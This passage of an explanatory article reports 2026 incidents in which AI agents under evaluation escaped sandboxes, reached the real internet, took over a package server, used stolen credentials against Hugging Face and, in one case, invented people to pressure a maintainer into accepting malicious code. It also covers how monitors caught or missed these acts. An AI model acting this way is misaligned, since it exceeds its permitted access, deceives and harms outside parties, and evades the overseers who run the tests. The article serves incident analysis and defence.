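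OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

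OpenAI stopped a later training run on September 20 after an agent got past a network filter. The filter controls traffic, so its failure doesn't show whether the boundary around the agent's machine held.

### Access granted on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what they could do with the resources a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July, in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks.

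In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs can't be treated as independent trials.

In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

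Here the virtual machines protected AISI from the agents, as intended, and no agent tried to break out or attack AISI's other systems. But the open network left systems outside AISI exposed to the agents.

AISI's 10 runs in 122 (about one in 12) aren't directly comparable with the six in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) that Anthropic first reported. AISI's agents all had internet access, whereas Anthropic searched a collection of runs in which access was only a possibility. The figures therefore don't show that AISI's agents were 2,000 times more likely to misbehave when they could get online.

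### Who noticed, and when

The time between the first known action and its discovery varied from three days to about seven months.

| Case | First known action | Discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | August | Collecting records for METR |
| Anthropic, the three cases disclosed in July | April | July 24 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
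| OpenAI, the July evaluation | July 8 | July 19 | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | An alert about data leaving a test machine |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken in. OpenAI's alert on July 19 at first seemed unrelated. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when the two companies found they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

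AISI noticed most quickly, although it had left the network open. Its general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic, and the team ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Anthropic had recorded what its agents did, but nobody looked at the relevant part of the record for months. Testers who assume an environment is offline have little reason to monitor its internet connection.

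### Faulty set-ups or better fault-finders?

These incidents can be read as ordinary engineering failures. In July, Anthropic called its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Somebody should have checked that the machines were offline before the tests began. OpenAI's problems also included familiar security mistakes with known remedies, such as a login shared by many containers, a kernel with a publicly known flaw and an alert that didn't stop the test.

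Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) offers some support for this reading. Anthropic searched recent tests run in its own sandbox software and found no agent that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Agents had used various configuration mistakes but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox.

The other reading is that capable agents now find mistakes faster than operators can fix them. OpenAI writes that groups of agents find gaps in security "with machine speed and comprehensiveness". For example, according to its July timeline, engineers discovered that agents had taken over the package server. The engineers rebuilt it on July 6 and blocked the flaws they knew about, but agents were back on the internet by a different route less than 48 hours later.

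Whether agents find a gap in a sandbox depends on the number of runs as well as the agents' skill. Suppose a sandbox has one gap, which an agent finds in one run out of 5,000. If the operator has an agent attack the sandbox 20 times before the evaluation, the chance of finding the gap is about 0.4 percent. Over 20,000 independent evaluation runs, the chance that at least one agent finds it is about 98 percent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and once they could leave each other messages, all of them could use a gap that one had found.

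Anthropic has also partly withdrawn its July explanation that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. It now regrets relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

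In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate would make an open connection dangerous. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models took the action only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

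One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one.

The engineering explanation is sufficient for the tests at Irregular, where closing the connection would have prevented every breach. It is less convincing for OpenAI, which had closed the connection and then repaired the first gap its agents found. Ordinary measures would still have greatly reduced the damage there, especially if staff had stopped the evaluation in June. But operators can no longer assume that agents will miss a small mistake, as might have happened with a weaker model or a few dozen runs.

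People who use agents for email or programming face less of this risk, because they don't ask the agent to attack anything and the released products have safeguards that these tests left out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and standing instructions from its products. The risk isn't zero, though, since the spreadsheet agent was doing an ordinary task when it ran into an obstacle.

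### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI immediately required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment, blocked all outgoing traffic and removed the package server. It also stopped all training and use of the internal model that had done most of the damage. In the longer term, it is putting one set of network controls around each sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster, so that an agent would have to defeat both.

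OpenAI needed microVMs because the containers had failed, but it also needed network controls to address the route that agents took to Hugging Face. With microVMs alone, agents could still have taken the same route through the package server.

OpenAI is also extending the automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An alert alone wasn't enough in June, so a new rule may be the more important change: people who receive an alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

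Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cybersecurity evaluations and built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any such action before the harness carries it out, and it also ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation.

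It now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same rules as its own staff:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default and can contact only the model's own service. The testers confirm this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers check that each task has a solution.
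- The prompt contains instructions such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim that there is no access.
- A monitor follows each run and ends it if the agent goes beyond the permitted targets.

The rule about wording is sensible and easy to follow, but it can't replace closing the connection. If Anthropic had forbidden Claude to use the internet, an open connection would not have contradicted the prompt, and Claude would have had less reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

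Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main incidents. The new classifier reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifier that checks risky actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the agent's repeated claims about a simulation led it to treat the incident as having no real consequences. A network log would have shown the connection to PyPI regardless of what the agent wrote.

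The companies ran these tests themselves on incidents they already understood, so the results don't show how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the company's four cases independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

Testers have not settled how much internet access an evaluation should allow. Irregular argues that testers need it to measure a model's abilities fully, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of common standards. Anthropic will allow internet access for unreleased models if the testers can reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its limits. AISI now requires a specific justification for granting access, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. In AISI's July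 tests, the malicious code stayed out of the public project only because the maintainer read and rejected it.
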